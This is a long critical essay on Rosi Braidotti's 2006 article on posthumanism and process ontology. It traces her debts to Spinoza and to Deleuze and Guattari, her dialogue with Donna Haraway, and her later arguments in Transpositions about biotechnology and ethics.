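# Rosi Braidotti's "Posthuman, All Too Human: Towards a New Process Ontology" (2006)

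## Braidotti's ideas of life and the subject before 2006

Rosi Braidotti's "Posthuman, All Too Human: Towards a New Process Ontology" (2006) is a twelve-page philosophical article in volume 23 of *Theory, Culture & Society*. It is a reading of the American theorist Donna Haraway, and it responds to several points in an interview with Haraway in the same issue. Braidotti argues that the human subject is an open-ended set of relations, not a fixed thing that happens to have relations.

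Braidotti is a philosopher and feminist theorist who became the founding professor of women's studies at Utrecht University in 1988. Before 2006 she published *Patterns of Dissonance* (1991), on women in French philosophy, *Nomadic Subjects* (1994) and *Metamorphoses* (2002). Her book *Transpositions* came out in the same year as the article. Her 2017 Yale lectures, also titled *Posthuman, All Too Human*, are a different text.

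The article is hard to understand without background. Braidotti uses the word *zoe*, her name for the life that humans share with everything non-human, only once. She never mentions Spinoza, although much of the underlying picture comes from him, and she says little about process ontology itself beyond remarking that relations come before substances. She explains these ideas elsewhere, above all in *Between the No Longer and the Not Yet*, a paper she wrote for a Slovenian philosophy journal (Braidotti, 2002).

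### Process and substance

An ontology is an account of what exists. A process ontology starts from change, whereas a substance ontology starts from things, each of which is what it is at any instant, and treats change as something that happens to them.

The water in a river is constantly replaced, yet everyone calls it the same river. For process philosophers, the river is the flowing itself, and it remains the same river because the changing water keeps a regular pattern. If the flow stopped for good, only a ditch would be left. Someone who thinks in substances would look for a thing that stays put, perhaps the riverbed, and treat the flowing as something that happens to it. The example goes back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, the founder of process philosophy in the West according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Philosophy*. Process philosophers accept that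 some things last, but they explain this as the regular behaviour of many interacting processes, whereas a substance ontology takes lasting things as its starting point.

Like the river, a person in Braidotti's account has no part that stays the same. Her "non-unitary" or "nomadic" subject is a temporary, embodied grouping of forces and relations with no single rational core. The traditional view is that a person does have a lasting part, a rational mind that owns a body and remains itself as it enters into relations with others.

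Braidotti drew her process philosophy from Spinoza, as read by two French writers of the 1970s. She did not draw it from Alfred North Whitehead, whose early twentieth-century process philosophy is the most comprehensive modern one.

### What she takes from Spinoza, and from Deleuze and Guattari

Spinoza's system is built on substance, which he defines in *The Ethics* as "that which is in itself, and is conceived through itself". He argues that there can be only one substance, which he calls God or nature. Under this monism, every person, animal and river is a passing modification of that substance rather than a substance itself, so a process thinker can use his system despite its focus on substance.

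Monism also removes Descartes' division between mind and body. *Spinoza on Mind, Body, and Numerical Identity* interprets Spinoza as holding that a mind and its body are one and the same thing, even though thinking and moving are so different that a mind cannot move and a body cannot think.

For Spinoza, all bodies belong to the same substance, and what distinguishes them is physical. A composite body is a number of smaller bodies that pass motion to one another in a steady ratio. It remains the same individual as long as that ratio holds, even if its parts change direction or the whole moves or stays still. Spinoza also holds that each thing "strives to persevere in its being", as the reference entry *Striving* translates it, and he calls this striving *conatus*. Angela Balzano's (2018) essay on the feminist and French rediscovery of Spinoza connects the two ideas, following the philosopher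 Genevieve Lloyd, who had taught Braidotti in Canberra. On this reading, a thing's striving consists in maintaining its ratio, and there is no separate subject that does the striving.

A thing's persistence never depends on that thing alone, because other bodies keep acting on it and raise or lower its power to act. Desire is this striving to persist once a person is aware of it. Spinoza holds that desire comes before judgement, so we call a thing good because we want it.

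In *Anthropos Redux*, a later defence of monism, Braidotti (2016) explains conatus as the freedom to affect others and be affected by them. This puts more emphasis on openness to other things than Spinoza's proposition in the *Ethics*, which is about each thing holding on to its own existence. His account gives her reading some support, since he holds that an encounter can strengthen a body as well as weaken it.

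She also adopts two Latin words for power, *potestas* for power that restricts and *potentia* for the capacity to act and grow. In *Metamorphoses*, Braidotti (2002) wants any description of a person's position to cover both. For the illegal immigrant, one of the figures in that book, *potestas* would be the border police and the missing papers, and *potentia* would be whatever the immigrant can still do, and with whom.

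Gilles Deleuze, a French philosopher, published a study of Spinoza in 1968. He and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari then turned Spinoza's system into a theory of how things change. According to Braidotti, they drew on Nietzsche and on Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of how individuals form, and concluded that matter is itself vital and organizes itself. In her work, "vitalism" means this view of matter, not the belief that a separate life-force is added to dead matter.

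Their word *assemblage* means a working combination of unlike parts. Braidotti's everyday example is a writer's day, which combines books, the purr of the PC, e-mails, music and concentration. If drink or constant snacking becomes part of the combination, it can start to do something quite different, even though the person is the same.

*Becoming* is the change that the members of such a combination undergo through their connection. In *Metamorphoses* Braidotti insists that it is neither reproduction nor imitation, so a writer who is "becoming-animal" is not pretending to be an animal. Her examples, taken from Deleuze, are texts by Kafka and Virginia Woolf in which another kind of sensibility breaks up the human-centred view of things.

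In the psychoanalytic tradition that Deleuze and Guattari attack in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), to desire something is to lack it. They treat desire as productive, as what makes connections in the first place. This is close to Spinoza's view that desire comes before any judgement of its object. Braidotti places desire outside the individual, in encounters between embodied subjects, "not all of them human", and complains that psychoanalysis had reduced it to heterosexual sex, preferably for reproduction.

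Hegel criticized monism, and Marxists who followed him thought Spinoza's view of the world mystical and politically useless, since they believed history moves by opposition. Braidotti replies that opposition is itself the problem. When a dominant subject defines itself against an other, "different from" comes to mean "worth less than", and women, colonized peoples and animals are all treated as inferior. If everything is a variation of one matter, difference need not imply rank. This seems right, but while it explains how people could think of difference without hierarchy, it doesn't explain how to make those who profit from the hierarchy give it up.

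### Zoe and bios in the 2002 paper

Braidotti's argument about life begins with an objection to the word itself. "Life", she writes, is half animal (*zoe*) and half discursive (*bios*). Bios is intelligent life, which can speak and reflect. Western thought has ranked it above zoe, and she blames centuries of Christian teaching for much of this: "Bios is holy, Zoe quite gritty." The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben makes darker use of the same two words, a contrast that matters more in *Transpositions*. Both halves meet in the human body, so the body becomes a place of political dispute. She thinks the old division between mind and body avoids that dispute.

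The ranking grants humans reflective control over their lives and leaves other beings the mere unfolding of biological sequences. Those other beings have always included some humans. The standard human of this tradition was male, white, heterosexual, Christian and a property owner who spoke the standard language, and anyone who failed to match was placed closer to zoe. Braidotti names woman as the sexual other and the native as the ethnic other, alongside the whole animal kingdom. On her account, ranking humans over animals and ranking some humans over others are a single operation, so challenging only one of them will achieve little. Her later work depends on this claim more than on any other in the paper.

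Braidotti writes that "my gender historically never quite made it into full humanity," and so her loyalty to the category is negotiable. One could object that a feminist who sides with the she-wolf accepts the association with nature that kept women down. Braidotti anticipates this objection and answers that she is describing a location, a starting position within unequal power, and not an essence of womanhood.

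Braidotti argues that zoe is also present in the people who rank it low. She describes a life in me that is part of what I am yet continues regardless of my will, "an impersonal force that moves me without asking for my permission". Cell division, for example, does not depend on anyone's consent. People who expect to be in control experience this life as alien, even monstrous, and guard the boundaries of the self as if they controlled them. Braidotti acknowledges that zoe can be harmful. Her examples include cancer, viruses and parasites, and a scene from the *Alien* films in which the heroine finds earlier clones of herself preserved in a laboratory.

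She then turns to the standing of consciousness, where her argument is weaker. She asks whether consciousness might be only a secondary way of relating to the world, no different in cognitive or moral worth from wolves howling at the moon. She puts this as a series of questions and doesn't argue for the answer she plainly favours. Most of what keeps a person alive does happen without consciousness, but an opponent could consistently accept her whole description of the body and still hold that consciousness deserves special standing.

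Braidotti calls this conclusion "bio-centered egalitarianism", which is also the heading of this part of the paper. She doesn't define the term, but its meaning is clear enough from the context. If the same generative force runs through humans and everything else that lives, having bios no longer entitles humans to rank above the rest. The prefix "bio" is unfortunate, since zoe is the half she is defending. She does not mean that life is sacred, as later in the paper she rejects the idea that life has self-evident worth and wants open, unmoralistic discussion of abortion, euthanasia and suicide.

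### An individual without a core

If zoe is impersonal and runs through everything, Braidotti has to explain why there are separate persons. She defines the individual as "a portion of forces that is stable enough" to sustain those forces and to go through constant change without being destroyed. The forces are flows, intensities and passions that solidify in space and consolidate in time into what people ordinarily call a self. This definition excludes the views that the individual is an inner rational essence or the unfolding of a genetic programme. The 2006 article repeats the definition almost word for word, but without the discussion that had led up to it.

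If I am a bundle of forces in constant change, in what sense did I write yesterday's letter, or owe the money I borrowed last year? Braidotti answers with what she calls the faithfulness of duration. She distinguishes it from attachment to an identity, which she says is often little more than "a social security number and a set of photo albums". A subject stays the same by remaining attached to certain coordinates in space and time while it varies around them. People can change pace and move across these coordinates, but nobody can occupy all of them at once, and change becomes destructive past a limit she calls the "threshold of sustainability".

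Braidotti explains the self's continuity largely through memory. She describes a body as "a portion of living memory that endures", and says the whole body stores memory, not only the mind. Remembering involves selecting and recomposing, so the self is never quite the same as it was but stays faithful enough to continue. This self closely resembles the river, and also Spinoza's individual, which survives the movement of its parts as long as they keep their ratio.

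This explains how a subject without a core could last, but it helps less in hard cases. Braidotti doesn't say how stable is "stable enough". She also ties memory to the imagination and expressly loosens its link to real experience, which makes it awkward to use memory to settle who did what. Her account gives no test for whether a patient with advanced dementia is still the person who signed the will. She wanted instead to describe persons in a way that makes change normal and shows that it need not be a threat.

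### *Metamorphoses* and the cyborg

*Metamorphoses*, which appeared in the same year as the paper, had already laid the groundwork for much of this at book length. In its prologue, Braidotti observes that thinking about A, or about B as non-A, is far simpler than thinking about what goes on between them, which is the task she takes on. She also asks what use a non-unitary subject is, and what kind of political and ethical agency it could have. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum was among those who feared that such ideas would lead to relativism, but Braidotti saw in them a chance to rethink political action. She admits that her deliberately associative style risks "sounding less than coherent at times", which is partly why her definitions are hard to find.

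The book also explains her use of *figurations*, figures that describe a real social position and also suggest another way of being a subject. Braidotti insists that they are not metaphors. The nomad, the exile and the refugee are people living in particular places under particular powers, and she notes that some of them die as a result.

The most famous figuration of the period was Donna Haraway's cyborg, a hybrid of organism and machine. Haraway, who had trained in biology and worked on the sociology of science, presented it in "A Manifesto for Cyborgs", published in the journal *Socialist Review* in 1985. She used it to blur the lines between human and machine, nature and culture, and male and female, and to give socialist feminism a figure that did not depend on a lost natural state. Her later books added a patented laboratory mouse and the dog as figures. By 2002 Braidotti had adapted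 the cyborg and given it a stronger economic emphasis. Her cyborgs include the fighter pilot who works with computers at more than human speed, and also the underpaid women and children in offshore factories whose sweat, she writes, fuels the technological revolution.

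## What the 2006 article argues, and where Haraway disagrees

Braidotti begins by placing Haraway in the tradition of Continental philosophy, which is unexpected because Haraway is an American with a doctorate in biology. Braidotti links her to French "bodily materialism", and in particular to Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of medicine who held that any theory of the subject must account for the fact that subjects are organisms. She also thinks that Haraway, unlike the French sociologist Bruno Latour, retains the idea of a subject who is ethically and politically accountable for what it does. Haraway drew a similar contrast in an interview for the same issue, *When We Have Never Been Human, What Is to Be Done?* (Gane, 2006). She regards Latour as an ally but has much more sympathy than he does with critical theory, the left-wing tradition of social criticism.

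### A posthumanist who had dropped the word

Braidotti calls Haraway's work "high posthumanism" and divides that category into two parts. The first is post-humanism, the criticism of "Man" as the universal measure of the human, which she treats as the trademark of the poststructuralist generation, the French thinkers around Foucault and Deleuze. The second is post-anthropocentrism, the criticism of ranking humans above other species, which she says is less widespread. A scholar can make the first criticism without the second, for example by exposing how "Man" excluded women and colonized peoples while ignoring the slaughter of animals. Haraway interests Braidotti because she makes both criticisms.

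Haraway doesn't reject the humanist inheritance, though. Braidotti quotes a passage in which Haraway describes how racism and colonialism flourished in "the travelling habits of the cosmopolitan Enlightenment" and ends by calling herself a child of that Enlightenment.

Braidotti thinks Haraway's account of power has overtaken Foucault's. Foucault described how modern institutions produce docile bodies that experts can know and manage, and he called this power over life biopower. Braidotti objects that his account fits an early twentieth-century system of production, whereas Haraway's "informatics of domination" describes power that runs through networks and communications. Braidotti credits this advance to Haraway's first-hand knowledge of technology. In the interview, Haraway is kinder to Foucault, saying that his idea of biopower "remains necessary" and only needs updating.

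By then Haraway had given up the word "posthuman", which Braidotti was applying to her. "I've stopped using it," she told Gane, because transhumanists, who hope technology will carry humanity to its next evolutionary stage, could too easily adopt it. When they discussed downloading human consciousness onto a chip, and Gane mentioned the roboticist Hans Moravec, she called such talk "a kind of techno-masculinism". She also found the word too restrictive because she wanted to question the whole notion of a species, and she now preferred to speak of companion species.

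Braidotti had read the interview and notes that Haraway is "very cautious" about the term, but still applies it to her. Braidotti's definition answers part of Haraway's complaint, because neither half of it concerns enhancement, and post-anthropocentrism covers the question of species that Haraway found missing. Vilslev (2024), in *Et kritisk posthumant subjekt?*, a Danish article on this exchange, also finds that the quarrel is partly over definitions, since Braidotti sets her posthuman feminism directly against transhumanism. But Haraway was worried about how other people would use the word, and a careful definition in an academic journal does little to change that.

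Haraway did not change her mind in her later work. *When Species Meet* (2008) came out in a series called Posthumanities, but it opens with the claim that "we have never been human", as the review *After Species Meet* points out, and if that is so, nobody can be posthuman. In a 2015 essay she called herself a compostist instead of a posthumanist, because we are all compost. The joke has a point, since many organisms make compost together and humans become part of it. A year later, in *Staying with the Trouble*, she acknowledged that posthumanism had nourished her thinking but said, in Vilslev's account, that she had become dissatisfied with it.

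Another review, *Telling Tales in Troubled Times*, faults Haraway for usually conflating "the posthuman" and "posthumanism." She had already done so in a single answer in the 2006 interview. The distinction matters because Braidotti means a criticism of humanism, while Haraway is mostly objecting to a prediction about human beings.

### Relations before substances

Braidotti argues that giving up "Man" as the universal measure still leaves a standard for knowledge, not just many points of view. She writes that post-humanism calls for process ontology and does not result in "anti-foundationalism", the view that knowledge has no foundation. In her account, the foundation is location, meaning the body, place and history from which somebody thinks. She describes a location as "an embedded and embodied memory", which a person can use against the dominant picture of who they are. Haraway calls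 the same approach "situated knowledges".

Braidotti has good reason to call location "anything but an instance of relativism". A woman who assembles circuit boards and the engineer who designed them each know things about the computer industry that the other doesn't, and each can be mistaken. What the assembler says about shifts and wages is still true or false, and knowing where she works helps others judge it.

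She then writes that the politics of location rests on process ontology "to posit the primacy of relations over substances", but she doesn't argue for that primacy. Her case for location doesn't establish it either, because someone who believes in fixed human substances can agree that people in different positions see different things. An argument for it would have to show that the assembler has no core apart from her relations to the factory, to other people and to her own past. The nearest thing to such an argument is in the 2002 paper and in Spinoza.

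Haraway holds a version of the thesis for her own reasons. She told Gane, "To be human is to be a congeries of relationalities," and meant this as a claim about biology and history. In her view, wherever researchers look, they find that humans came into being together with other organisms and with tools.

Haraway is also wary of autopoiesis, the theory that living systems produce and maintain themselves. She credits her student Astrid Schrader with the reason: "nothing self-organizes", because whatever appears to organize itself depends on something else. This is awkward for Braidotti, who elsewhere follows Deleuze and Guattari in describing matter as self-organizing. Perhaps the two views are compatible if the "self" is the entire web of relations and never a closed unit inside it, but Braidotti doesn't discuss this in the article. Haraway was meanwhile drawing on the philosopher Isabelle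 Stengers's readings of Whitehead, so she was approaching process philosophy by a route Braidotti had not taken.

### The oncomouse and the dog

In Freud's theory, a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other shape what it wants later. Braidotti uses "Oedipal" more loosely, for any account that reduces desire to family relations. She thinks psychoanalysts correctly describe present-day culture as family-bound and male-dominated, and she "would never blame psychoanalysis for bringing the bad news". She objects to those who treat this arrangement as permanent. She thinks Haraway comes close to resisting psychoanalysis altogether, but the two hardly disagree about it. In the interview, Haraway calls Freud's unconscious "only a neighbourhood analysis, although rather a powerful one" and says that people still need some reworked idea of it.

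If the Oedipal story is not permanent, the imagination could include characters besides mother, father and child. Braidotti finds them in Haraway's cyborg, coyote, trickster and oncomouse.

Braidotti gives the oncomouse the most attention. Researchers at Harvard engineered a laboratory mouse to carry a gene that made it prone to cancer, and in 1988 it became "the first patented animal in the world". People made it as a commodity, and she describes it moving between patent offices and research benches. The patent covered a type of animal rather than individual mice, and included descendants that inherited the gene. In the interview, Gane reminds Haraway of her earlier argument that patents recast organisms as human inventions.

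The mouse is also kin to Haraway, who calls it "my sibling" and writes that "s/he is my sister". The kinship rests on a disease that both can have, since the mouse develops tumours so that women with breast cancer may live. Braidotti describes "a mammal rescuing other mammals" and compares the oncomouse to Christ. The comparison understates the laboratory's responsibility. Braidotti writes that the mouse "sacrifices herself", but a caged mouse has no choice. "Scapegoat", which Braidotti also uses, is more accurate, because people sacrifice the mouse and some of them stand to make money.

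Finally, the mouse fits no fixed category. It breathes and breeds like any other mouse, but somebody designed it and somebody owns the design. Braidotti calls it "a nomadic device" because it blurs the line between what is born and what people manufacture. Its tumours, price and legal status all come from its relations to a laboratory, a market and a group of patients. Describing it as a mouse with an extra gene is accurate but leaves out these relations, and so nearly everything that matters about the animal. It is the article's best illustration of what it would mean to put relations first, though Braidotti doesn't present it as one.

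Braidotti asks what kinds of bonds people can form with creatures like the laboratory mouse, and how they could sustain them, but she leaves the question open. The article needed to answer it, because someone who calls the mouse a sister could either close the laboratory or continue the experiment with more sadness.

Dogs are an easier case than the oncomouse, because the relation visibly changes both the person and the animal, and it is clearer what the person owes the animal. In *The Companion Species Manifesto* (2003), Haraway asks whether the cyborg or the companion species is the more useful figure for "livable politics and ontologies". As Braidotti reads her, Haraway draws a direct line from the cyborg and the oncomouse to the dog. Each is a compound of nature and culture, and Braidotti wants people to accept the dog as kin without treating it like a baby. Haraway tells Gane something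 similar when she describes training with her own dog. They learn to concentrate on each other and play a game with arbitrary rules, which neither could do before and neither can do alone.

### Deleuze, Derrida and the old woman's dog

Braidotti and Haraway disagree most sharply over which philosophers help them think about animals. Braidotti thinks that Jacques Derrida, the founder of deconstruction, reduces the animal to a general symbol of otherness and that his approach stays within language, whereas becoming-animal is not a metaphor. She finds "a far deeper alliance" between Haraway's companion species and her own nomadic subject, and says that Haraway shares with Deleuze a serious materialism and "a rigorous theory of relationality".

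Haraway says nearly the opposite a few dozen pages earlier in the same issue. Derrida wrote about standing naked in front of his cat, and she credits him, alone among philosophers, with letting a real cat get his attention. But she thinks he then went back to his own embarrassment without wondering what the cat cared about. She considers Deleuze and Guattari "much, much worse" and calls their chapter on becoming-animal "an insult". She says they show no curiosity about actual animals and glorify the wolf pack while scorning old women and their dogs.

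Braidotti objects that Derrida turns animals into language, but this doesn't answer Haraway, who likes him because he writes about one particular cat. The printed article's references include the essay in which the cat appears, but Braidotti doesn't mention the cat in her manuscript.

Braidotti concedes more on Deleuze. She agrees that his texts on becoming-woman and becoming-animal "can be problematic if not downright disappointing", and adds that this "is not a tragedy". She argues that nobody has to be a Deleuzian, and that readers should take the concepts that work and treat Deleuze with "gentle but resolute betrayal". She recommends reading Haraway in the same way.

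This entitles Braidotti to her own version of Deleuze, but it doesn't show that the concept of becoming-animal can be kept without its contempt for domestic animals, which Haraway doubts. To show that, Braidotti would need an example of becoming-animal involving a pet. Instead she acknowledges what she calls a dissymmetry between Haraway, who brings the dog into a new kind of family, and Deleuze, who returns the animal to its territory. Here she uses the word "zoe" for the only time in the manuscript, describing it as connecting species. She is herself suspicious of pet culture and of people who grow sentimental about their closeness to animals.

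Haraway criticised Deleuze and Guattari again in *When Species Meet*. Leston (2015), in *Deleuze, Haraway, and the Radical Democracy of Desire*, quotes her presenting them as "the enemy" and accusing them of "misogyny, fear of aging, incuriosity about animals", although she also remarks that "what we want seems so similar". Leston argues that when Deleuze and Guattari call people who like cats and dogs fools, they are attacking the habit of treating a pet as a member of the family. Haraway has a very similar complaint about dogs treated as "athletic toddlers in fur coats". Leston's reply is better than Braidotti's because it addresses the passage that offended Haraway. But he concedes that Deleuze and Guattari attend more to animal becomings than to flesh-and-blood animals, which was a large part of Haraway's complaint.

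In *Haraway against Deleuze, or, Must We Like Pets?*, Buchanan (2024) counters that Haraway has misunderstood the concept and glosses over how far human exceptionalism governs every dealing with animals, especially pets. He has a point about pets, since even a well-loved dog doesn't choose its owner, but that would not excuse the remarks about old women.

Haraway also complained that people kept calling her a Deleuzian, though she had refused to read Deleuze and Guattari until the year before the interview. She saw this as one of the ways women thinkers "are made to seem derivative of male philosophers". Braidotti is open to the same charge because she compares Haraway with Deleuze throughout the article, but Haraway exempts her: "My Deleuze is Rosi Braidotti's feminist trans-mutant". This lends some support to what Braidotti says about betrayal, since the only Deleuze Haraway will accept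 is one Braidotti has already altered.

### Monsters and money

Braidotti next turns to science fiction and horror for pictures of the posthuman present. She trusts these genres because they are "mercifully free of grandiose pretensions", and thinks they depict contemporary culture more honestly than respectable literature does. Haraway's mutants and hybrids interest her for the same reason. Among them, the cyborg, the animal and the monster no longer count as failed humans. She asks whether the fault lies with a social imagination that can register new kinds of subject only as deviants. Her suspicion is reasonable, but science fiction is mixed evidence for it, because audiences also go to these films to cheer when the alien dies.

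Braidotti insists that none of this does away with class or political resistance. She writes that money flows through stock exchanges that "always work and never sleep", and that capital also trades in body fluids: "the cheap sweat and blood of the disposable workforce" in the third world, and the desire of first-world consumers. This vivid but very short passage gives no example of a firm profiting from living matter and doesn't explain how one would, which she attempts to do in *Transpositions*. She then turns to the power of visual media and sides with Haraway against the "satellite/eye in the sky", a way of seeing presented as if it came from nowhere.

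Gane asked Haraway whether she saw any hope in "vitalist opposition" to the commodification of life, which would set life's own creativity against the market. She replied that human labour is no longer the only source of profit, because biotechnology also draws on the productive powers of organisms. She therefore finds it too narrow to describe commodification as enclosure, as when landlords fenced off common land. She says genomes come into being through the action of "many players, human and not", so commodifying them involves more than a company taking what was already there.

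Haraway said she didn't know whether her own view was vitalist, but she also said, "It's not vitalist opposition." She wanted people to work inside these new forms of production, strengthen whatever in them is not oppressive and build alliances. Braidotti doesn't respond to this in the article. It is a serious objection to anyone who imagines life as an innocent force outside the economy, and a reader couldn't tell from the article alone whether Braidotti does.

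### Criticism by affinity, and the future

Under the heading "Neo-asceticism", Braidotti argues that critics should start from affinity with what they write about, because nobody can begin to understand "that towards which one has no affinity". The asceticism is withdrawing from the competition in academic institutions, which she says reward narcissism and paranoia. This gives critics room for more generous passions. They should then create concepts, without speaking on behalf of others or laying down the truth. Her model is Haraway's "modest witness", an observer who is involved in what she observes, knows that she may be wrong, and is still "rigorously committed to testing and attesting".

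This is sound advice for book reviewers, but it can't be right as a rule about knowledge, since historians of fascism understand a good deal about people they find repellent. Haraway and Braidotti didn't follow it either. Haraway made her point about Deleuze and Guattari by being furious with them, and Braidotti shows little affinity with Derrida. The rule may also explain why the article is frustrating as an argument. Braidotti is so intent on affirming Haraway that she rarely pursues a disagreement far enough to settle it.

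Braidotti ends by arguing that people draw the energy to act now from the thought that there will be a tomorrow: "Only the yearning for sustainable futures can construct a liveable present." A desire is sustainable if it helps to create the conditions for a future. A fishing company's desire to empty a bay for one season's profit would fail that test. The test is harder to apply when two groups want different futures that could both last.

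Braidotti praises Haraway as a prophetic thinker and calls her work "post-secular thought at its best", but says of her own hope for the future that "This is not a leap of faith". She calls the change she hopes for "an active transposition", something like a genetic mutation in culture, and refers readers to *Metamorphoses* and *Transpositions* for how desires could be made sustainable. Haraway, by contrast, told Gane that a manifesto carries a hope for which "You don't have any ground". She called this hope "a kind of act of faith", though one that also comes from seeing that people's lives are not finished even in the worst conditions.

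## Transpositions: life as a commodity and an ethics drawn from Spinoza

The article refers readers to Braidotti's *Transpositions*, which had gone on sale on 1 February 2006, months before the journal issue's December date. When she passes quickly over the trade in living matter in the article, or leaves open how people could sustain a bond with a laboratory mouse, she is relying on the longer case she had already made in the book. Her paper on Deleuze and Guattari in the online journal *Rhizomes*, *Affirming the Affirmative*, also consists of extracts from the book, as she explains in its first note.

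Hemmings (2010), in *On reading "Transpositions"*, suggests treating *Transpositions* as the last book of a trilogy, after *Nomadic Subjects* and *Metamorphoses*. Braidotti described a subject without a fixed core in the earlier books. In *Transpositions* she asks what ethics such a subject could have, with chapters on moral debates, difference, nature, the subject and death.

### Jumping genes

The title comes from music and genetics. A musician who transposes a tune moves it to another key. In genetics, transposition occurs when a stretch of DNA moves from one place to another. Barbara McClintock discovered this in maize in the 1940s. A mobile stretch can insert itself into a gene for purple pigment and disable it, leaving the kernel pale. If the stretch moves out again in a few cells while the kernel is growing, the descendants of those cells turn purple and the kernel is speckled.

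Braidotti knew this work through Evelyn Fox Keller's biography of McClintock, and discusses it in the book's prologue, which she reprinted with small changes as *Transformations* (Braidotti, 2018). She concludes that what a gene does depends on its neighbours and on the cell around it, so it is not a fixed unit that issues instructions on its own. The same pigment gene, for example, colours a cell or leaves it pale depending on what has landed in the gene. This illustrates relations coming before substances better than anything in the article.

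She then goes too far, writing that genetic changes are ultimately "under the control of the organisms". Stress can make mobile stretches of DNA move, but the plant doesn't control where they land, and many of these moves are harmful. Her argument doesn't need the stronger claim, because living matter can be active without controlling its genetic changes.

### How life becomes property

Braidotti's argument about biotechnology starts from this activity, which she thinks all living things share. She connects the new biology with philosophies, like Spinoza's, that assume "one living matter". In an everyday example of this common biology, diabetics have since the 1980s injected insulin that bacteria make using a human gene. The gene works in bacteria because they and humans use almost exactly the same genetic code.

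Insulin also illustrates how life becomes a commodity, since bacteria make it and a company sells it. In *Bio-Power and Necro-Politics*, Braidotti (2007) uses the term "bio-genetic capitalism", which she credits to the theorist Luciana Parisi, for this kind of economy, where investors look for profit in life itself. Two years earlier, in *A Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism*, she had borrowed a harsher word, "bio-piracy", from the Indian environmental activist Vandana Shiva to describe the exploitation of whatever women, animals, plants, genes and cells can generate.

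Braidotti gives few details of actual cases, but Shiva was involved in one. In 1994 the European Patent Office granted the US Department of Agriculture and the chemical company W. R. Grace a patent on a fungicide made with neem seed oil. Indian farmers had long used neem to protect their crops, and the office revoked the patent in 2000 after Shiva and others opposed it.

Braidotti quotes Haraway, who describes a database that holds the human genome as "legally branded intellectual property", so that Man the species becomes "Man the brand". The example is ambiguous, because Haraway mentions in the same sentence the laboratory's duty to make the sequence public. Gene patents are a clearer example. When *Transpositions* came out, the American company Myriad Genetics controlled patents on two genes whose mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, and American women who wanted the full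 test generally had to buy it from Myriad. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA.

This kind of economy has already weakened the belief that humans are exceptional. A patent holder can profit from a woman's gene, a tree's seed or a mouse in much the same way, and Braidotti calls the result a "posthumanist system". She doesn't celebrate it. Investors may overlook the line between species, but they still treat people unequally. Some people own the patents, while others have what she calls, following Shiva, disposable bodies, which are collections of organs "up for grabs".

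Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas had both recently defended the human being, warning that biotechnology threatened human nature. Braidotti answers that the "Man" of their tradition never included everyone. She also thinks the liberal individual offers a poor defence against the market, because companies already sell individuality as brands and personalised goods (her slogan for this is "I shop therefore I am").

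This is the weakest step in the argument. Laws against selling kidneys rest partly on the idea that the human body is not merchandise, and one could extend that protection to other living things without giving up that idea. Braidotti partly concedes this. She adds human rights to her theory "as an extra booster", and she regards the new humanism of anti-racist and postcolonial writers as an ally. But she doesn't accept human superiority as the foundation of ethics.

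### Technology as an escape from the body

Even if nobody can restore the old human being, Braidotti rejects as firmly as Haraway does the hope that technology will let us leave it behind. *Affirming the Affirmative* describes this hope as a flight from the embodied self into "the fake transcendence of a machine". People with replacement parts still have bodies. Following the critic Anne Balsamo, Braidotti observes that people who dream of immortality through technology also fear flesh-eating bacteria and resistant viruses. In the 2002 paper she had already mocked the "cyber-freaks" who wanted to dissolve the self into the matrix, because she thinks a subject without limits would destroy itself.

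She also objects on economic grounds, because she regards the dream of being wired as part of the biotechnological capitalism she criticises. In the 2002 paper she questions the "democratic" promise of the internet, claiming that hardly 20 per cent of the world's households had electricity. That figure is far too low, since about three quarters of the world's people had electricity by then, but she was right that access to the new technology was very unequal.

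Braidotti is not hostile to technology. She says Deleuze used the word "machinic" to describe how any living being works by connecting with things outside it, and she complains that readers have mistaken it for praise of computers. On this view, a body's relation to a pacemaker is like those it already has with food and bacteria, and gives no reason to expect immortality.

### Bare life and genetic responsibility

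Readers who know the word *zoe* from Giorgio Agamben's *Homo Sacer*, as many would have in 2006, are likely to misread Braidotti. Agamben's title refers to a figure in Roman law whom anyone could kill without committing murder. His "bare life" is what remains of a person once a sovereign power has stripped away all legal and political standing. In *Bio-Power and Necro-Politics* Braidotti describes it as "that in you which sovereign power can kill". Her own zoe, by contrast, will carry on without any particular person. She writes that death is "overrated", and she thinks Agamben shares an old philosophical habit of defining life by its end, which makes him gloomy about both power and technology.

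Agamben and Braidotti are mostly answering different questions. When a government holds a man in a camp without papers or a trial, Agamben's idea describes his position exactly, and Braidotti's claim that life is generative is of little help to him. Her account works better for the neem seed and the breast-cancer gene, which are valuable to a company because of what living things can do. She also addresses killing. Citing the political theorist Achille Mbembe, she calls power over life and "necro-politics", the politics of death, two sides of the same coin.

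Her criticism of the sociologist Nikolas Rose and the anthropologist Paul Rabinow is milder. Braidotti (2006), in *Affirmation versus Vulnerability*, reads them as heirs of both Foucault and Kant, and says they locate ethics in rational individuals taking responsibility for their own biological existence. A woman who learns that she carries a breast-cancer mutation, for example, might have regular scans, join a patients' group and warn her sisters. Braidotti grants that this makes people more clear-sighted about their bodies. But she worries that governments dismantling the welfare state could make health care depend on whether patients have behaved responsibly. She sees signs of this in campaigns against smoking, drinking and excess weight.

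The danger of abuse is real, but it doesn't refute the idea. Braidotti's better objection is that Rose and Rabinow, as she reads them, start with a person who manages a body. Braidotti would start with the relations that put the woman in her position, including who owns the test and whether she can pay for it.

### Turning negative passions into positive ones

Braidotti distinguishes morality, an established set of rules, from ethics, which concerns which relations increase a subject's power to act and which diminish it. She takes this view of ethics from Spinoza, who held that joy accompanies a rise in our power to act and sadness accompanies a fall. He also held that we become freer as we come to understand the things that affect us.

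Braidotti wants people to transform negative passions into positive ones. She calls a passion negative when it has become stuck, as when the pain of a betrayal keeps someone in a permanent present. She does not ask anyone to deny the pain, and she thinks change without pain is impossible. Her examples include exiles and migrants, who can come to belong in several places at once after losing a homeland. The loss remains, but it becomes part of a larger life.

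Defining the good as whatever increases my power to act could license selfishness. Braidotti replies that people who harm others immediately harm themselves, because they lose some of their own *potentia* and inner freedom. That is plausible for a father who frightens his children and loses their affection, but much harder to believe of a shareholder whose dividends depend on a factory he will never see. Braidotti asserts the loss without showing that it occurs. Her ethics depends heavily on this claim, since she has given up the universal rules that would otherwise forbid the harm.

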